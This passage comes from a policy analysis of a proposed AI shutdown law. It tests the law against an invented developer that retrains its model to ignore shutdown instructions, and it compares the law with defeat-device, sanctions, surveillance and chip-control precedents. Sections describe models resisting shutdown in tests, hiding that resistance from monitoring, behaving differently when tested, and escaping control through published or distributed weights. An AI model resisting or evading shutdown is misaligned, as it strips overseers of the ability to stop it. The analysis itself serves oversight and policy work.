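Ostrel is unlikely to publish only to escape the law, because its competitors would get a $150 million model for free. But a company might publish for other reasons, such as attracting developers, and end up outside the law anyway. EU rules formally prevent this, because open-source providers are exempt from some duties only if their model doesn't have systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. After publishing such a model, the provider keeps its duties but can no longer withdraw the model, so the Commission could fine the provider but couldn't recover the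 copies.

### Retraining the model to disregard a shutdown instruction

In the last change, Ostrel retrains the model itself to disregard instructions to shut down. The company might have an innocent reason, such as customers' agents repeatedly abandoning long jobs because of stray text telling them to stop, or its managers might want to make a government order useless.

AI models have resisted shutdown in tests. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* cites a Berkeley study in which seven frontier models did so. In the case considered here, the company wants the system to resist, which does not fit the bill's definition of loss of control.

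#### When resistance is intended

Under the bill, loss of control requires a goal that the developer or operator did not intend, and Ostrel intended this one. A model that resists a government order because its maker trained it to is still under its maker's control. Read literally, the definition therefore excludes a system that a company deliberately builds so that officials can't stop it.

The department would point to one of the examples that follow the definition, a system "subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism". Unlike the other three examples, it doesn't refer to the developer's or operator's instructions or authorization, so the drafters might have wanted subversion to count whether or not anyone had approved it. Ostrel would reply that the word "including" introduces the examples, so each of them still has to involve an unintended goal. Ostrel probably has the better argument.

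The sponsors' stated purpose can support either reading. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes powerful systems that can "go rogue" or "resist human intervention". That sounds like a machine defying the company that runs it, which supports Ostrel's reading. But a court could reason that Congress wanted systems people can stop, and that a company shouldn't escape the law by deliberately doing what the law was meant to prevent.

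The definition is harder to apply when the developer and operator are different companies. If a cloud provider tries to stop its copy of the model and the model resists, the developer, Ostrel, may have intended this even though the operator did not. The phrase "intended by the developer or operator" could mean that one company's intention is enough. Under that reading, Ostrel could authorize its model to resist the cloud provider's attempts to stop it, and the law would not treat this as a loss of control.

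The trigger for ten deaths or $100 million in damage also requires conduct that a developer or operator didn't intend. Ostrel would have less success avoiding this trigger, because if the model kept running after a stop instruction and people died, the department could say that Ostrel intended the model to resist but didn't intend the conduct that killed them.

#### Interference with an instruction

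The department's best basis for an emergency order is the trigger for sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful shutdown instruction. This trigger doesn't mention anyone's intention, and it isn't limited to acts by the system, so it could cover Ostrel's decision to retrain the model.

But an incident requires interference with an instruction. If Ostrel retrains the model in March and nobody tries to stop it until June, the incident arguably doesn't occur until June. The Secretary can't give that first instruction, because the emergency power only becomes available after an incident. A drill wouldn't count either, since the bill excludes structured testing. The instruction would have to come from a court, from an agency using another law, or from one of Ostrel's own engineers, and the company could avoid giving one if it wanted the model to keep running.

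A customer's instruction telling an agent to stop would probably not be enough, because the instruction has to be to shut down a covered technology, which seems to mean more than ending one customer's job.

Concealment is a separate trigger that doesn't depend on intention either. If the retrained model hid its resistance from Ostrel's monitoring software, the Secretary could act without waiting for a shutdown instruction. A model that resisted openly would not meet this test.

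#### The duty to maintain the capability

The Secretary has another remedy that does not require an incident. CISA's rule requires Ostrel to maintain the technical ability to stop inference and shut the model down. If engineers can still end the process on the servers after the retraining, Ostrel has kept that ability, however the model responds to a written instruction. But if the shutdown procedure relies on the model's cooperation, or the model can interfere with the controls, Ostrel has lost the ability and broken the rule.

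A failed drill would be useful evidence that Ostrel had breached its duty to maintain the capability. The exemption for testing applies to the definition of an incident, not to this duty. The Secretary therefore couldn't order a shutdown over the drill but could fine Ostrel up to $2 million a day. Ostrel takes in about $1.6 million a day, so it couldn't afford the maximum fine for long. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue if a violation had occurred or was about to occur, and a judge could then order Ostrel to restore the capability.

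This change weakens the legal duty less than most of the others do, although the quickest remedy may be unavailable. The problem may also go unnoticed, because the bill requires a report only after an incident, and retraining a model isn't one. That is another reason for CISA to require drills and a shutdown path that the model can't reach.

### Thirty days to correct a defect

Ostrel might still avoid a penalty under the clause that excuses technical defects corrected within 30 days of discovery. The maximum fines for an emergency order would total $600 million over 30 days, as much as Ostrel earns in a year.

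A deliberate change isn't a defect in the ordinary sense. If an email showed that managers had ordered the retraining to obstruct the government, the clause shouldn't help them. But Ostrel could say it had only wanted agents that ignored stray text, and that the model's disregard of genuine instructions was a side effect. That might be true and would be hard to disprove, since the same retraining could serve either purpose.

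The 30 days begin when someone discovers the defect, but the bill doesn't specify who. If only the company's own discovery counts, the 30 days never begin for a company that never tests its shutdown procedure. A company could also release a new version every month, each with a new defect, and correct each defect within the limit.

CISA can't remove the clause, because Congress wrote it into the bill. Drills would reduce the harm, since a failed drill would establish the date of discovery. Congress could do more by excluding deliberate changes and emergency orders from the clause, and by counting time from when a reasonably careful company would have found the defect.

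### What a rule could repair

The table shows the results for Ostrel. "Text" marks a conclusion that follows from the bill's plain words, and "reading" marks one that a court might reject.

| Change | Does the legal duty survive? | Would an order work in practice? | What CISA could repair by rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the company | Yes for subsidiaries (text); no if an unrelated company takes enough of the sales (reading) | Yes, though it may take two orders | Count all revenue from the model |
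| A new model every year | Probably, if a court counts the models together (reading) | Yes | Count revenue from all of a company's large models |
| Internal use only | No (text), unless the company still sells another large model (reading) | Yes, easily | Drop the third-party condition, with some legal risk |
| Servers abroad | Yes (text); less certain if the whole company moves (reading) | Yes, while the company has a reason to obey | Require staff in the US who can carry out a shutdown |
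| Published weights | For the company's own service only (reading) | Only on the company's own servers | Clarify the duty before publication; nothing afterward |
| Retraining to disregard shutdown | Yes, through the duty to maintain the capability (text) | Yes, if engineers can stop the model without its cooperation | Require drills and an independent way to stop the model |

CISA can't use its power to update definitions to change what counts as a covered incident or loss of control, so only Congress could clearly extend the emergency power to intended resistance.

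The annual updates could also come too late, because Ostrel could sign a contract with a cloud provider in a few weeks, while CISA might take a year to respond. A broader law would reduce this problem by binding anyone who runs a sufficiently capable model, regardless of their revenue or who uses the model. It would also cover many small companies and universities, which is presumably why the sponsors set the revenue test so high.

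### The same change under a law of obedience

A law requiring models to obey a named official would be easier to apply to Ostrel's retraining. The company would break that law as soon as it started using the retrained model, whatever its motive and even if no one had given an order. Officials could check compliance by sending the model a signed test command.

The practical result would be worse. An order under the Kill Switch Act goes to Ostrel, whose engineers can end the process without the model's cooperation. A law of obedience would instead send the order to the model, which Ostrel has changed. If the model doesn't comply, the official has a legal claim against the company, but the system keeps running. A successful test command wouldn't fully solve this, because a model that obeys a test may still disobey a real order.

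If the weights are public, other people could make the same change, perhaps as a side effect of training the model for something else. The original developer would have complied with the law, and officials would have to find whoever made and ran the altered copy. A law of this kind would be unwise to omit an ordinary shutdown power as a backup.

### Who answers for a modified model

The EU has published the most detailed guidance on who is responsible when one company changes another's model. If Ostrel retrains its own model, it remains the provider, the retrained model counts as the same model, and Ostrel has to keep assessing and reducing its systemic risks. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act lists loss of control among those risks, and the Act's definition of a systemic risk doesn't depend on what the provider intended.

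When another company retrains a model, the Commission's guidelines treat that company as the provider only if the retraining significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which for Ostrel's model would be about $50 million of computing. A company that spent $5 million training the model to disregard shutdown instructions would be far below that threshold, even though it had changed the property that matters most in an emergency.

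If a company doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing power the original model took to train, the cutoff for becoming a provider of a model with systemic risk is instead a third of the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. That much retraining would cost about $5.8 million, at $2.50 an hour for a chip that completes 400 trillion useful operations a second. A company that knew how much computing power Ostrel had used could do almost nine times as much retraining before it became a provider.

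The Commission could argue that a modification using less compute than the one-third figure still makes the modifier a provider if it greatly increases systemic risk, because the figure is only an indication. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass that figure, and a modifier would quote this in its defense. Neither the FAQ nor the Commission's guidelines are legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would have the final say.

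Below the threshold, responsibility is unclear. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that a lightly modified model complies. This implies that the original provider remains responsible for changes it didn't make. Orrick sees an exception if the modifier sells the result under its own name. That could matter more than the one-third figure, since companies often put their own brand on a model they have retrained. The guidelines also don't specify whether small modifications are added together, so a company that spent $5 million a month on retraining would pass $50 million within a year without knowing whether it had become a provider.

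The original provider may not learn of the changes, because the Act doesn't require modifiers to report them. Orrick recommends that providers put reporting duties, audit rights and limits on retraining into their contracts. Ostrel could do this with a business customer that licenses its weights, but would have little chance of enforcing such terms against anonymous people who download the weights. An open-source model might also lose its exemptions if its terms are strict, although the Commission allows proportionate restrictions for safety. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes part of the uncertainty to the lack of a clear definition of an AI model, which leaves open whether anyone regulates some modified models.

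The Kill Switch Act would leave a similar gap for a different reason. If a company downloaded Ostrel's weights, retrained the model to resist shutdown and earned $40 million a year from it, the model would probably still count as a covered technology because of the computing power Ostrel used to develop it. But the law wouldn't cover the company, because it would earn too little, and Ostrel would have no control over the company's copy.

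In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research center, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) would judge whether a modified model is new by changes in its behavior rather than by the computing power used to modify it. This suits Ostrel's case much better, since a modification that takes little computing power can have a large effect and one that takes a lot may have almost none. It is also harder to administer, because a company can estimate the computing power it will need before it starts but can measure a change in behavior only afterward, and the result depends on the tests. A modified model that disregards shutdown instructions would look the same as the original unless one of the tests told it to stop.

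## What other industries' laws do when operators disable a control

A company can also design a product to pass its tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognized when they were being tested. Lawmakers outside AI have had decades to deal with companies that disable a control, give it up, or withdraw a product rather than weaken it, and some of these disputes have reached court.

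### Volkswagen's defeat devices

The US Clean Air Act bans "defeat devices", which are parts or software that weaken a vehicle's pollution controls. The Environmental Protection Agency's summary, *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations*, describes the ban as covering devices that intentionally get around emission standards. The statute's own test is easier for the government to meet, because it requires only that disabling a control is a principal effect of the part and that the company knew this or had good reason to know it.

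A carmaker needs a certificate from the EPA before it can sell a model. In its application, the carmaker must disclose any software that changes how the pollution controls work. Software that weakens them in normal driving is lawful only for a few reasons, such as protecting the engine from damage.

Volkswagen's cars had undisclosed software that detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. One clue the software used was that the wheels were turning while nobody moved the steering wheel. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

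The first of these cars went on sale in 2008, and California's air regulator, CARB, reports in *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* that the software was used through model year 2015. The official laboratory tests couldn't expose the cheating because the software detected them. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, used portable equipment to test cars on ordinary roads and found far higher emissions. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, their work raised the questions that led regulators to the software.

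Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled nearly 500,000 cars for an update that barely helped. In September 2015, after regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesels until it gave an explanation, it admitted the cheating, which had lasted about seven years. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, mostly for buying back cars and compensating their owners. Two employees went to prison in the United States.

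A similar rule for AI would ban any change if the company knew or should have known that a principal effect would be to disable a shutdown mechanism. This would cover the intended resistance that the AI Kill Switch Act seems to leave out, and would weaken Ostrel's excuse that it only wanted agents to ignore stray text. A company that retrains a model to ignore stray text should know to check whether it still obeys a real instruction to stop. A disclosure duty would help even more. If Ostrel had to report any training that affected how its model responds to shutdown instructions, officials could penalize it for failing to report without having to prove its motive.

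Detection would be harder with AI than it was with cars. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the test-detecting code, so investigators could find it and ask who had approved it. Retraining spreads a change across billions of weights, and a model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Outsiders also have less access. The university researchers could test a Volkswagen by driving it, but a customer of a hosted model can't check whether its operator can turn it off. An inspector would have to test the shutdown on the live service, without warning, on servers the inspector picks.

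The EPA could also refuse a certificate, and that power finally made Volkswagen admit what it had done. No American regulator has to approve an AI model before its release, so officials couldn't hold up Ostrel's next model until the company answered their questions. The Kill Switch bill relies on fines instead. At $2 million a day, seven years of violations would cost up to $5.1 billion, more than Volkswagen's penalties, but the department would first have to discover the violations.

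In 2020 the EPA estimated that owners had removed the pollution controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups over about a decade. The Clean Air Act also bans this, and the agency has concentrated on the companies that sell the necessary kits, because they are fewer and easier to find than the drivers. For open-weight models, officials could pursue people who publish versions without safeguards, or tools for removing the safeguards. That would keep altered copies off the best-known websites, but it would do less to stop people from sharing them, because copying a file is free and requires no mechanical work.

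### Tornado Cash and software without an owner

Volkswagen could repair its cars whenever it chose to. The developers of Tornado Cash deliberately gave up the ability to change their software.

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum, a public ledger of payments kept by a network of independent computers. Anyone can see every payment on the ledger, so people who want privacy use a "mixer" such as Tornado Cash. A user puts 100 units of Ethereum's currency into a shared pool and receives a secret key, which later releases 100 units to a different address. If thousands of people use the pool, an observer can't easily tell whose money went where. One user donated to Ukraine this way so that Russian hackers couldn't trace him, and North Korean hackers used the pools to launder stolen funds.

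The programs, called smart contracts, run automatically. At first the developers could update the pools. In 2020 they held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants that permanently removed their ability to update at least twenty contracts, including the pools. Since then nobody has been able to alter, delete or turn off those contracts.

In August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash's property. OFAC treated Tornado Cash's smart contracts as foreign-owned property that it could block, mainly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Six users sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them on November 26, 2024.

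In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Willett (2024) wrote for the three judges that property ordinarily means something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep other people from using it. Because no one can keep anyone from using the pools, the judges held that the pools aren't property and the Treasury can't block them.

The Treasury pointed to its own regulations, which define property to include contracts and services "of any nature". Willett answered that a contract needs two parties, and that a user of the pools deals only with code. He rejected the lower court's comparison of the pools to a vending machine, which also makes sales without a shopkeeper, because the machine's owner can restock, unplug or destroy it. He also said the pools are not services, because services take human effort and the pools are tools that somebody else may use to provide a service.

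Willett also noted in the opinion that the software's pools kept running despite the sanctions, and that the North Korean hackers could still take their money out. He acknowledged the drawbacks of leaving uncontrollable technology outside a 1977 statute but said that only Congress could change the statute.

The ruling covers only contracts that nobody controls. Developers can disconnect a contract that they are still able to change, and BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* suggests that the court's reasoning would not apply to an organization that keeps some control over its network. This gives developers a perverse incentive to throw away the keys that let them change a contract, because doing so avoids the risk of sanctions. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* describes legislation that requires certain blockchain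 organizations to keep their contracts upgradeable, and warns that doing so may expose the contracts to sanctions.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on March 21, 2025. It cited "novel legal and policy issues" in using sanctions against evolving technology, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit’s Decision*. Under the delisting notice from OFAC (2025), the assets of one individual, the developer Roman Semenov, remained blocked.

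Courts still convicted people who made the software. In August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. The Department of Justice said that he and his co-founders had made more than $12 million, and that he kept moving money from one large theft after the FBI had publicly attributed it to North Korea. The jury couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial on both charges, while Storm asked the judge to throw out his conviction. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced a third developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. The judges held him responsible for how the software worked because he had helped to design it that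 way.

Published weights resemble the pools because the developer can't take them back. But somebody owns the computer that runs each copy and can unplug it, as with the vending machine. An order could still reach the people who run copies, if officials can find them. A model split across thousands of volunteers' machines would be a closer parallel to the pools. If others were ready to take over whenever one dropped out, an order to any single volunteer would achieve almost nothing.

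Congress could amend the sanctions statute to cover software that no one owns. The government could then punish Americans for using the pools, but it would still have no technical means of shutting them down.

The Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024, and the Fifth Circuit decided for itself in this case what "property" meant. A court might likewise decide for itself what "operates" means in the Kill Switch bill. CISA would be in a stronger position than the Treasury was, because the bill expressly requires it to update some definitions, but it would still need an operator to send the order to.

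### Britain's notices and Apple's encrypted backups

British law requires some companies to keep a surveillance capability and tell the government before they weaken it. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can issue a "technical capability notice" requiring a company to maintain the means to hand over customers' data when the authorities have a warrant or similar authorization. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company normally can't reveal that it exists.

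The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* added a second kind of notice, which requires a company to tell the home secretary about planned changes to its services a reasonable time before making them. The government can use it only with companies that have already assisted under the surveillance law, and only for kinds of change ministers have listed in regulations. The home secretary must first consult the company and consider the cost. These notices are secret too, and a court can enforce them by injunction.

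Technology companies objected that the notices could intrude on other countries' sovereignty and make Britain a less attractive place to offer services, according to the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill briefing* from techUK, an industry association. The Home Office replied that a duty to notify gives ministers no power to prevent a change.

Another part of the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* does let the government delay a change. A company that receives a capability notice can ask the home secretary to review it. Until the review is over, the company doesn't have to comply with the disputed part, but it must not make relevant changes either. The Home Office's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 codes of practice and notices regulations* is a consultation on the detailed rules for the new notices and the length of reviews.

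The best-known dispute concerns Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts a customer's cloud backups so that even Apple can't read them. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had ordered Apple to provide a way into this data, including that of users abroad, according to Silicon UK's *Court Rejects UK Government Bid For Secrecy On Apple Case*. The Home Office said it wasn't seeking blanket access and would need authorization for each account request.

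Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users that month. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* reports that the company said it had never built a "backdoor or master key" and never would. Without the setting, Apple holds the keys to those users' backups and can answer a warrant. The government therefore gained much of the access it wanted to new customers' data without Apple having to build anything. The change also left British customers' backups easier for a thief to read than those of customers elsewhere.

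Apple also challenged the order in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for complaints about surveillance. Britain dropped the broad demand after American objections, then issued a second notice limited to British users. Apple challenged that one too. The campaign group Liberty (2026), which has its own case against the notices, announced on August 4 that the tribunal had told it of Apple's new complaint.

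For 21 months after Apple withdrew the setting, the government would neither confirm nor deny that an order existed. The tribunal confirmed it on November 19, 2026, finding that the government hadn't shown that confirmation would damage national security (The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*). The order still stands. TechRadar's *A victory for privacy* reports that the setting remains unavailable in Britain and that a final hearing is expected in 2027.

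Apple's main objection would carry less weight against a shutdown law, because a developer can stop its own servers without exposing anyone's data, whereas a way to read encrypted backups weakens the protection customers chose. There is also less reason for secrecy. A suspect who learns that the police can read one service will switch to another, but an attacker gains little from knowing that a company can turn off its model.

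The duty to give notice is the part of the British system that would be most useful for regulating AI. Congress could require developers to give CISA 60 days' notice before publishing a model's weights, giving another company a copy to run, or replacing the shutdown mechanism. Keeping the list short matters because developers constantly retrain and update their models, and officials would soon stop reading the notices if they received one for every update.

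Notice alone would not be enough. If officials learn that Ostrel will publish its weights in 60 days but have no power to stop it, they have only gained time to prepare. One remedy, based on the British rule on reviews, would be to require a company that disputes an order to leave things as they are until somebody decides the dispute. This rule would need a firm deadline, and preferably a judge, because otherwise an agency could block a release indefinitely by never finishing its review.

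Apple's response also shows the limit of a national capability duty, which a company can meet by withdrawing the product that causes the conflict. Withdrawal suited the government quite well for encrypted backups. But if an AI developer withdrew its model from Britain, the model would keep running elsewhere, beyond the reach of a British shutdown order.

### Wiretaps and the carriers' duty

The United States gave telephone carriers a narrower duty in the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA). Digital exchanges and mobile phones were making it harder for the police to tap a line. The Act requires carriers to be able to isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to the government, along with records of the numbers involved, when a court order or other lawful authority permits it. A carrier employee must take part in switching on each tap inside its exchanges,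 so the police can't do it alone from their own offices. A court can fine a carrier up to $10,000 a day for failing to comply.

Congress also barred officials from dictating the design of a carrier's equipment or stopping it from adopting a new service. A carrier doesn't have to decrypt what its customers have encrypted unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. It can therefore offer encryption to which it holds no key, and give the police only scrambled data when they bring an order.

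In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended CALEA to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision the next year. CALEA still didn't cover messaging apps, and WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for all its users in 2016. The police can still get the traffic from a carrier, but neither the carrier nor WhatsApp can read the messages. Companies didn't have to evade the law to do this, because the law Congress wrote allowed it.

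The strongest reason for that choice is that intruders have abused the access that carriers did keep. In 2004 and 2005, somebody secretly activated interception software inside Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, hackers linked to China broke into several American carriers. The FBI and CISA confirmed that the hackers had copied information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests. That information could show a foreign spy service which of its agents the FBI was watching. By December, federal officials were recommending encrypted messaging to the public.

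The FCC ruled in January 2025 that CALEA itself obliges carriers to secure their networks against break-ins. It withdrew the ruling that November, under new leadership.

The Kill Switch bill's standing duty is similar to CALEA's, since both leave the company in control of the mechanism. The AI counterpart of CALEA's encryption exception would be a rule that a developer doesn't have to stop copies it can't reach. That would be fair to a developer whose weights were stolen, but a developer could escape the duty by publishing its weights. Congress could keep the exception for theft and deal with publication separately.

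A shutdown mechanism is also less attractive to spies than a wiretap. An intruder who taps a phone wants to stay hidden, perhaps for months, but turning off a popular model reveals the break-in within minutes, and the company can restart the service. A saboteur might still want to interrupt the service during a war or a hospital emergency.

The more serious risk comes from requirements a government might add beyond the switch, such as a way to direct models remotely. An intruder who gained access to that channel could change how a model treats certain users without anyone noticing, much as the intruders in Athens listened to calls without interrupting them.

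### Which legal tools survive the loss of control

These cases offer four legal tools: a ban on disabling a control, a duty for a company to keep the capability, a duty to give notice before a change, and liability for the maker. The tools differ greatly in how well they work once nobody can stop every copy of a system.

| Tool | Where it comes from | While a company controls the model | After nobody can stop every copy |
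|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the disabling | Defeat devices | Works if inspectors can test the live service | Can punish those responsible, but can't restore control |
| Require the capability | CALEA and British capability notices | Works while the company stays within the law's reach | Fails, because no one can comply |
| Require notice before a change | British amendment of 2024 | Works if officials can delay the change | Too late |
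| Hold the maker liable | Tornado Cash prosecutions | Gives the maker a reason to be careful | Still applies to a maker whom a court can reach |

The duty to keep a shutdown capability fails most completely, because it assumes that somebody can still use it, and after the Tornado Cash ceremony nobody could. A court could have ordered the developers to shut the pools and fined them every day, but the pools would have kept running. An order to recall published model weights would fail for the same reason.

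Liability lasts longest, because it attaches to people instead of software. Storm's conviction doesn't depend on whether he could still change the pools. But liability doesn't stop software that is already running, and prosecutors generally have to show what the maker knew. The government's case against Storm was that he kept running a profitable business around the software after he knew whose money was passing through it. It would be much harder to convict a developer who published a model's weights, earned nothing from the copies and knew only that some stranger might misuse them. The Dutch court's reasoning, which was based on the software's design, would cover more cases. If legislators applied it to every harm that a published model contributed to, careful developers would probably stop publishing, while developers beyond the reach of any court would continue.

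A law can ban companies from giving up control. It could have forbidden the 2020 ceremony, just as the Clean Air Act forbids carmakers to install defeat devices. For AI, this would mean banning the publication of the most capable models' weights. Such a ban would protect the government's ability to stop a model, but it would also take away benefits of open models, such as the freedom to inspect them, adapt them and keep using them after the developer loses interest. Those losses would be certain, while the danger varies by model.

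A better rule for most models is to require developers to give notice before release and let the government delay it briefly. Suppose Ostrel told CISA in March that it would publish its model's weights in May. Government testers could spend April examining the model with its safeguards removed. If it gave reliable instructions for a nerve agent, or they found something comparably dangerous, the government could ask a judge to block the release. Otherwise, Ostrel could publish on schedule. Testing can miss dangers, especially in only a month. But after publication, officials would have to find the people running copies one at a time, unless the chips running those copies had their own controls.

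## Control through chips and cloud providers

Every copy of a model runs on chips, and many operators rent theirs. If an operator can't or won't stop a model, a government could turn to the companies that supply the chips or computing power. It could order a cloud provider to cut the operator off, require chips to report their location, or require chips that stop working unless an authority keeps renewing a license. As of December 2026, American officials can restrict some rentals of computing power abroad, and Nvidia has begun to impose location checks on some customers. Licenses that keep chips running are still a proposal.

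### Ordering a cloud provider to cut off a customer

A cloud provider can suspend a customer's account within minutes. The provider's software then halts the customer's rented machines and rejects the credentials that would start new ones. A cut-off would therefore work even if Ostrel, the invented developer, had retrained its model to ignore shutdown commands. It would also work if Ostrel had split itself up or renamed its model, as long as the law applied to whoever was renting the machines.

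A cloud customer can move its model quickly if it has somewhere else to run it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which Ostrel could copy to another provider in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Officials would therefore have to alert every large provider at once, and a company with its own servers wouldn't need a provider at all.

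No American law was written to let the government order a cloud provider to cut off a dangerous model. The Kill Switch bill apparently wouldn't bind a provider that only rents out the machines on which someone else runs the model. A FRONTIER Act order could bind such a provider, because it would also cover anyone who knowingly helped the developer continue.

### The November rule on rented computing

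The closest existing power is the rule on remote access to chips that took effect on November 19. Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that this made Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand some of the largest importers of AI chips.

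The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center that will rent more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Russia and 20 other countries, or to their subsidiaries. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip completed 400 trillion useful operations a second, 750 of them would need more than ten years to reach the FRONTIER Act's training threshold. The rule therefore applies even to customers who are far from able to train a frontier model, though 750 chips are plenty to run one.

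The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad. If a foreign data center starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a license, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centers already doing this have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Such restrictions could limit their supply of new chips but wouldn't turn off the ones they have.

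BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, as it did to Anthropic in June, if particular chips might serve a restricted customer. Such a letter comes close to an individual cut-off order. But the power depends on who the customer is, not on what its model does, so the rule wouldn't apply if a French company's model were attacking hospitals from the same data center.

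The rule may not survive a court challenge either. It departs from BIS's earlier advice on cloud services, and WilmerHale finds it unclear whether the statute authorizes the whole rule. BIS now says these rentals have been illegal since October 2023, when it barred the export of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China. If so, many data centers broke the law for three years while BIS did little to tell them. Nvidia supports legislation that would explicitly authorize the rule, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

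### Checking where chips are

A ban on exporting chips to a country is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips went after the sale. In November, Nvidia's restricted B300 chips turned up in a data center used by China Telecom, according to *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* (Tom's Hardware).

To check a chip's location electronically, a server in a known place can send the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, or about 1,000 if the signal went through optical fiber. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away but can't make it seem nearer. The method can distinguish Singapore from Shanghai,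 but probably not from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait.

The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. The bill introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a weaker version by 42 votes to 0 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). That version gives the department a year and lets it settle for periodic on-site audits (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the bill passed, if ever.

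Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, rightly notes that the bill doesn't require audits to be random or unannounced. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can hide the evidence.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster wants the bill to pass and has nothing in writing from Nvidia, which didn't respond to the report.

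Nvidia's later conduct supports him. On November 30 it announced that it would require some overseas "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in AI computing) to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes a free service that monitors the health and integrity of large groups of chips. The software can also verify which chips a customer has and where they are, so that BIS can audit them. Nvidia will also visit sites after delivery.

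The software covers more than 100,000 chips. By comparison, Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers alone by May, though none had shipped. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalty for customers who don't comply. The company could presumably refuse to sell them more chips.

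Congress may soon replace this private arrangement with a legal duty. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill included the Chip Security Act by early November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports that by December 4 congressional leaders had agreed to keep the act in the final bill, which would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The bill had not yet passed, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

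Location checks would expose an operator that moved its chips to a forbidden country, but not one that left them in place and copied its model weights abroad, because the checks show where a chip is but not what it is computing.

### Chips that need a license to run

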